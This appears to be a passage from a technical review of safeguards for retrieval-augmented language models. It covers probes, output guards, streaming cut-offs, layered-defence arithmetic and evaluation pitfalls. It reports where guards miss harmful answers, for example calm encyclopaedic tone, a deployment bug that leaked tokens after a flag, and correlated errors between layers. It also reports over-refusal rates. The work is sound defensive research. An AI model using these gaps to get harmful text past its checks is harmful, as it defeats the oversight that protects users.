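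A probe seems well suited to long inputs, because the guarded model has already processed the documents and the probe uses the same amount of compute per token however long they are. But the documents also shape the hidden states that the probe reads, so harmless text on a dangerous subject could still mislead it. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate classifiers did. They also truncated the exchanges in their probe tests to 20,000 tokens. A company that uses another developer's API can't add a probe, because only someone who runs the model can do so.

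### Correct answers that the guards passed

An output check can miss a harmful answer even when the dangerous information is stated openly. In the tests by Indira Saravanan and Fraser, Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each answer was correct, and three guards voted separately on whether it was harmful. Averaged over the five models and four document conditions, 24.3% of answers were correct and 17.4% were flagged. Even if every flagged answer was correct, the guards passed at least 28% of the correct harmful answers. The true share is probably higher, since some flagged answers must have been incorrect.

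Indira Saravanan and Fraser read such responses and found two large groups. In one, the guards passed answers they probably should have flagged, typically descriptions of historical events or nonviolent crimes. In the other, the model hedged, as when Ministral-3-8B was asked how to spread misinformation and described the techniques in detail after a disclaimer that its breakdown was for "educational/analytical purposes only."

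What the guards' policies cover may explain some of the misses on nonviolent crime. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran ShieldGemma with policies on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. It flagged 0.2% of the responses about fraud and 0.8% of those about financial crime, while WildGuard flagged 16.2% and 23.0%. When one of three guards hardly ever flags a subject, a majority vote usually flags a response only if both of the others do.

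Tone is a more general problem for RAG, because answers based on reference works tend to sound like them, and guards' training data may contain few unsafe examples written that way. Zhao and colleagues had base models, which lack safety training, write unsafe examples for Qwen3Guard because safety-trained models seldom write unsafe text. A base model's answer to a harmful request may read quite differently from a calm paragraph on the history of incendiary weapons.

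Comparing responses with reference answers avoids the problem of tone, and Claude's accuracy labels matched human ones 95–96% of the time. A live system has no reference answers, but a developer who has labelled dangerous passages at indexing time could check whether a response repeats quantities, materials or steps from them. This check is untested, and it would also flag answers given to a history student with a good reason to ask.

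### Harm that depends on the source or the user

Some responses are harmful only because of where the information came from. For example, a sentence giving an employee's salary is a serious leak if the system took it from a confidential file. A guard that checks only the sentence cannot detect the leak, so the system has to control access to the file before retrieval.

Whether a response is safe also depends on the user. Indira Saravanan and Fraser point out that the information that is dangerous to give a schoolchild differs from what is dangerous to give a trained intelligence officer. A hospital could use a looser threshold for logged-in staff, but the application has to supply the user's login status because it isn't in the response.

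Nor can a check on the final answer undo what an agent did earlier, such as sending harmful queries to outside services.

### Text already on the screen

A streaming check can only stop text that the user has not yet received. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 10,000 responses to attacks, of which their system blocked 96.7%. When they cut each response off where the output classifier would have stopped it, 117 of the shortened texts were still harmful. Late stopping exposed harmful text in 1.17% of attempts, on top of any harm in the 3.3% that the system did not block.

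Errors in the surrounding software can also let flagged output reach users. During Anthropic's red-teaming, one attack appeared to defeat the classifiers completely because a deployment error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the response. That is about a fifth of an average response, and enough for a list of ingredients.

A developer can hold back the newest text until the guard has checked it. A 40-token buffer delays the text by 0.8 seconds at 50 tokens per second. Removing text from the screen after the guard flags it is weaker protection, since the user may have read or copied it, and a voice assistant can't take back what it has already said.

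### What to do after a flag

The simplest way to handle a flagged output is to block it. When a streaming classifier stops an output, Anthropic's API returns the partial text, marks the reason for stopping as "refusal" and gives a category such as "cyber". It still reports token use for billing. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's guide, which told developers to write their own explanation for the user, the API did not supply one.

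A block can also affect the rest of the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, refusals continue until the developer removes or rephrases the turn that caused the first one, or clears the history. Clearing the history could erase an hour of discussion about an uploaded contract. A RAG application can often limit the loss by removing only that turn and its retrieved passages. Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* also advised developers who met frequent refusals from Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1 to try Sonnet 4, which had different restrictions. Switching models may help people with harmless questions, but it also gives people with harmful ones a second attempt.

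The system can instead rewrite the flagged part. Zhao and colleagues combined their streaming guard with CARE, a method that discards the recent text after a flag, has the model reflect on the problem and lets it try again up to five times. It keeps 40 tokens in a buffer so that it can withdraw them before the user sees them. They tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small model, on a benchmark made up mostly of harmful requests:

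| Qwen3-4B | Safe, Qwen3-235B as judge | Safe, WildGuard as judge | Quality score | Extra wait (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, unguarded | 47.5% | 64.7% | 50.0 | none |
| No reasoning, with rewriting | 85.7% | 95.7% | 66.4 | 70.1 |
| Reasoning, unguarded | 43.8% | 59.0% | 58.1 | none |
| Reasoning, with rewriting | 72.0% | 88.9% | 67.8 | 101.0 |

Safety improved considerably, with an average added wait of one to two seconds at 50 tokens per second. The rise in quality is harder to interpret, because when a request is harmful, a judge may rate an answer higher simply because it is safe. Zhao and colleagues do not give separate results for harmless requests, so the effect on benign users is unclear. In principle, false alarms should affect them less than they would with blocking, because they still get an answer, with a paragraph reworded.

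Repeated attempts also give the guard more chances to miss an unsafe draft. If every draft is unsafe and the guard misses 15% of them, with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes in the first draft and five retries is 1 − 0.85⁶, or about 62%. CARE reduces this risk because the model's reflection should make later drafts safer, but generating the same answer again would not.

When a RAG answer is flagged, the system can instead answer again without the documents. In the experiment by An and colleagues, Llama-3-8B rarely gave harmful answers without retrieval. It would probably give them more often for questions that had already led to a flagged answer, which An and colleagues did not test. As after filtering, this fallback helps benign users only if they ask about well-known facts and the new prompt lets the model use its own knowledge.

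The last option is a safe summary, which keeps the general explanation and leaves out the details that could help someone cause harm. It suits a student who wants to know how a type of weapon changed a war. For a nurse who needs a dose, it is no more useful than a refusal, and it could be more dangerous if it looks complete. The system should therefore include a notice that something has been left out.

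## Combining the measures and testing the result

A system that filters passages and also checks its answers should let through less harm than a system with only one of these measures. The size of the reduction depends on how often both layers miss the same cases, which developers seldom measure. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth." The usual estimate multiplies the layers' miss rates, which is valid only if their errors are independent. For example, if one layer misses 40% of harmful cases and the other independently misses 20%, 8% get past both.

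### An illustrative example

The figures in this example are invented, except for one correlation. A RAG system without safeguards receives 1,000 harmful questions and gives 100 unsafe answers. Of these, 60 come from harmful passages. The other 40 come from harmless passages and the model's own knowledge, so a passage filter cannot prevent them. The filter misses 40% of the harmful passages, and an output check misses 20% of the unsafe answers. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the model always answers safely once the filter has removed a harmful passage.

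If the errors are independent, 60 × 0.4 + 40 = 64 unsafe answers reach the output check, and about 13 get past it.

Two layers built on similar classifiers will tend to miss the same things, such as dangerous details in a calm, encyclopaedic tone. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the chance that both layers miss a case as

m₁m₂ + ρ √( m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂) )

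where m₁ and m₂ are the miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. With ρ = 0.43, a value taken from two real classifiers described below, the chance rises from 8% to 16.4%. The system then gives 60 × 0.164 + 40 × 0.2 ≈ 18 unsafe answers.

The layers also cost harmless users some answers. Suppose that the filter loses the answers to 3% of benign questions and the output check blocks 2%, with the same correlation. For 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign questions, the results are:

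| Layers in use | Unsafe answers, independent errors | Unsafe answers, correlated errors | Benign answers lost, independent errors | Benign answers lost, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter | 64 | 64 | 30 | 30 |
| Output check | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Both | 12.8 | 17.9 | 49 | 39 |

The filter prevents 36 unsafe answers by itself. When added to the output check, it prevents 7 more than the check alone if the errors are independent, and 2 more if they are correlated. If 1% of all requests are harmful, adding the filter loses about 400 benign answers for each additional unsafe answer it prevents with independent errors, and nearly 900 with correlated errors.

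Delays add up when the layers run one after another. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports about 23 milliseconds per search for a retrieval filter and 45 for a response check, together 2.1% of the 3.2 seconds GPT-4 took to respond. An agent that searches three times and checks its response once would wait about 114 milliseconds. A guard model that reads every passage would probably take longer than this filter, which only compares numerical representations of the text. Withholding the answer until the check finishes adds a much longer wait before the first words appear.

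### How often layers miss the same cases

The correlation in the example comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested checks on the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database. The test included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Two judges built on Claude models each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. Combining judges from different vendors helped little.

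Pairing one of those judges with a layer of 174 text-matching rules worked much better. The rules missed 13.4% by themselves, but the pair missed only 1.3%, about what would be expected if their misses were independent. Each layer's own accuracy still matters, because the rules missed 53% of the actions in a collection they did not cover well. But making a layer more accurate doesn't always improve the combination. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but the judges had already caught every additional action that mattered.

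Text-matching rules would probably help less in RAG, since an encyclopaedia article rarely contains a telltale command. The nearest equivalent is to combine measures that work differently, such as training the model to refuse and checking its output. Using several passage filters may add little over using one. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) found that layers fail in the same way if they all judge the retrieved passages as a group.

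Testing safeguards separately can also underestimate how often the combined system refuses benign requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around one model. They predicted a false refusal rate of 60% from each safeguard's separate results but measured 83%, possibly because some safeguards change the prompt that later ones receive.

### Studies that tested measures together

Nawal and colleagues provide a rare test of two measures on retrieved web pages, separately and together. One was an output filter using Llama Guard 3. The other changed the order of events, so that the agent fetched the page in an earlier turn, before it received the harmful request. Averaged over eight open models, the share of answers that scored at least 3 on their five-point harm scale was:

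| When the agent fetches the page | No output filter | Output filter |
|---|---|---|
| After the harmful request | 46.4% | 5.1% |
| In an earlier turn | 38.1% | 4.3% |

The filter let through about 11% of the harmful answers in both rows, so the two gains multiplied almost exactly as they would if the measures were independent. Fetching early also lowered the filter's false positive rate from 21–25% to 15–19%. These rates come from harmful requests, so they don't show how many harmless users the filter would block. Fetching early raised average accuracy on 94 trivia questions from 68.5% to 85.0%, which makes it attractive even though it lowers the rate of harmful answers by less than one percentage point when the filter is already on.

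Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, used the same classifier twice in a system without retrieval. The classifier, Jev, returns a probability for a yes-or-no question. The system blocked prompts with a high harm score, passed those with a low one, and had Jev review the answers to the rest. The review lowered the share of harmful prompts answered from 6.5% to 5.6% and raised refusals of benign prompts from 1.6% to 4.0%. A researcher judged only seven of the 13 answers it blocked to be harmful. These results are roughly what the example with correlated errors would suggest, but the target model was very small, and Jev reviewed the answers without the questions.

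Deep-research systems, which plan, search and write a report, offer more places for a guard. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, added guards one at a time to a system running on o4-mini and tested it on 828 requests:

| Guards in use | Defence success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4% | 13.7% |
| Input | 45.1% | 6.4% |
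| Input and plan | 48.4% | 6.5% |
| Input, plan and sources | 50.1% | 6.8% |
| Input, plan, sources and output | 53.7% | 6.5% |

The input guard accounts for 59% of the gain, but it was added first, so its share includes every case that a later guard would also have caught. The source guard added little, probably because it detected only about 12% of the malicious references. Replacing the guard model with GPT-5 raised defence success to 62.5%, an increase about equal to that from the last three guards combined. Over-refusal may have fallen because the guards can rewrite a mildly problematic request instead of rejecting it. The benchmark also includes malformed and oversized requests, so defence success measures more than safety from harmful content.

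*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) also found that adding prompt rules to a guard model stopped more attacks on a research agent than the guard did alone, and added a small delay.

### The smallest test that can credit a measure

To credit a gain to a measure, a developer has to change that measure and keep everything else the same. A minimal test would include:

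- **Questions:** harmful ones, and benign ones on the same dangerous subjects;
- **Documents:** none, answer-bearing, on-topic without the answer, and random;
- **Length:** at least three lengths, with the same amount of text in each document condition;
- **Measures:** every combination of on and off.

The 346 harmful questions in RAG-Safety-Bench could make up half of the test questions. With an equal number of benign questions, three lengths and two measures, each model would have to write 27,680 answers. Five measures have 32 combinations, but a developer could reduce these to 12 by testing none, all five, each one alone, and each set of four.

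Comparing results across the document conditions helps explain why a measure reduces harm. A passage filter should reduce harm mainly when a document contains the answer. If it reduces harm just as much with on-topic documents that lack the answer, it may be removing harmless text. A measure that reduces harm just as much without any documents is improving general safety. A measure that counters dilution should help more as the input grows.

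Testing layers of defence together matters because how much each one helps depends on the others. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested defences against planted documents alone and in combination. The retrieval layer contributed 0.435 by itself and 0.148 with the generation layer on, because both caught many of the same passages.

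Switching a layer off to measure its contribution can still give a misleading result. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) examined 19 layered defences, 16 of which measured contributions by removing or isolating components. For a stage that receives only the cases other stages send it, the paper recommends a second test that replaces the stage with a constant output. In *MutMem* (2026), an earlier layer removed all the planted text, which left the last layer nothing to do, so the test could not measure its contribution. When *The Price of Safety* (2026) stacked four defences, one lost access to the data and crashed on every question. The crash made the bug obvious, but a silent failure could have looked like a valid result.

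Sample size limits what such a test can detect. A perfect passage filter would lower Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers to the questions from An and colleagues by about 1.3 points, which is four or five answers out of 346. A developer would need thousands of questions to measure an effect that small.

OpenAI's system cards, like the model reports from Cohere, xAI and Reflection, can't replace this test. OpenAI reports GPT-5.5's scores on disallowed content by category of harm. For GPT-5.6, it deliberately chose difficult conversations and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. In its multi-turn tests of GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI counted unsafe messages anywhere in the conversation, not only at the end. A test of search agents could usefully count unsafe queries the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that observing no failures in its alignment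 tests does not establish reliability across settings.

### Unwilling or unable

Models in RAG-Safety-Bench sometimes refused because they lacked information rather than because the request was dangerous, as Phi-4 did in its reply about the gardening documents. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had a Claude model separate the two kinds of refusal. Of 6,920 responses, 4,065 counted as refusals. Refusals that cited missing information generally became more common with on-topic documents, and even more common with random ones.

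The difference between refusing on safety grounds and replying that the documents don't contain the answer matters most for passage filters. By removing the answer, a filter can turn an unsafe response into the second kind of refusal. That prevents harm, but the model is no more likely to refuse on safety grounds, and the protection fails whenever the filter misses a passage. A test should therefore report the two kinds of refusal separately and repeat the question with a document that contains the answer.

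The labels need checking too. When people disagreed with Claude's labels, they almost always thought the response was not a refusal. Phi-4, for example, apologised for lacking documents and then answered from general knowledge. Some responses gave two reasons for refusing, as when Gemma said that the documents contained nothing about increasing radioactive fallout and that the subject was unethical.

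Simple phrase matching is less reliable than WildGuard for identifying refusals. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), WildGuard's labels matched the human labels on 96.3% of the responses where the people agreed with each other, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's work, phrase matching counted a harmless answer about pineapples joining political parties as a refusal.

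### How the judge changes the result

Of the three automated judges in RAG-Safety-Bench, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard agreed with each other most (Cohen's kappa of 0.66). ShieldGemma agreed less with each of them (0.47 and 0.48). Llama Guard 3 flagged 14.1% of the responses, ShieldGemma 16.9% and WildGuard 19.6%.

These figures are enough to estimate how an output filter would look to each judge. Suppose a developer used Llama Guard 3 to replace every response it flagged with a refusal:

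| Judge | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 14.1% | 0% | 100% |
| WildGuard | 19.6% | about 7.5% | about 62% |
| ShieldGemma | 16.9% | about 8% | about 51% |

Every row uses the same filter. It looks perfect in the first row because the judge is the same model as the filter, so the judge marks every unsafe answer the filter misses as safe. A developer should therefore never score a system with a model that one of its layers uses.

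The topic of the responses also matters. ShieldGemma flagged 33.0% of the responses about chemical weapons and Llama Guard flagged 15.8%, so a measure that prevented every flagged response would appear to achieve about twice the reduction if ShieldGemma were the judge.

Judges can disagree about individual answers and still support the same conclusion. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), three other judges agreed with the main one on 85–91% of responses, yet the protected model complied with between 1.96% and 2.82% of harmful queries whichever judge scored it. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that the broad trends were similar for all three guards. The choice of judge matters more when the gain is small or when a layer resembles the judge.

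The rule for counting uncertain verdicts can matter as much. One of Yang's judges often referred actions to a person for review. It missed 1.4% of harmful actions if referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. The second figure is the right one for a system without human reviewers.

People should also read the answers behind any surprising score. When GPT-5.5 scored only 0.868 on hateful content, OpenAI traced the result to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.
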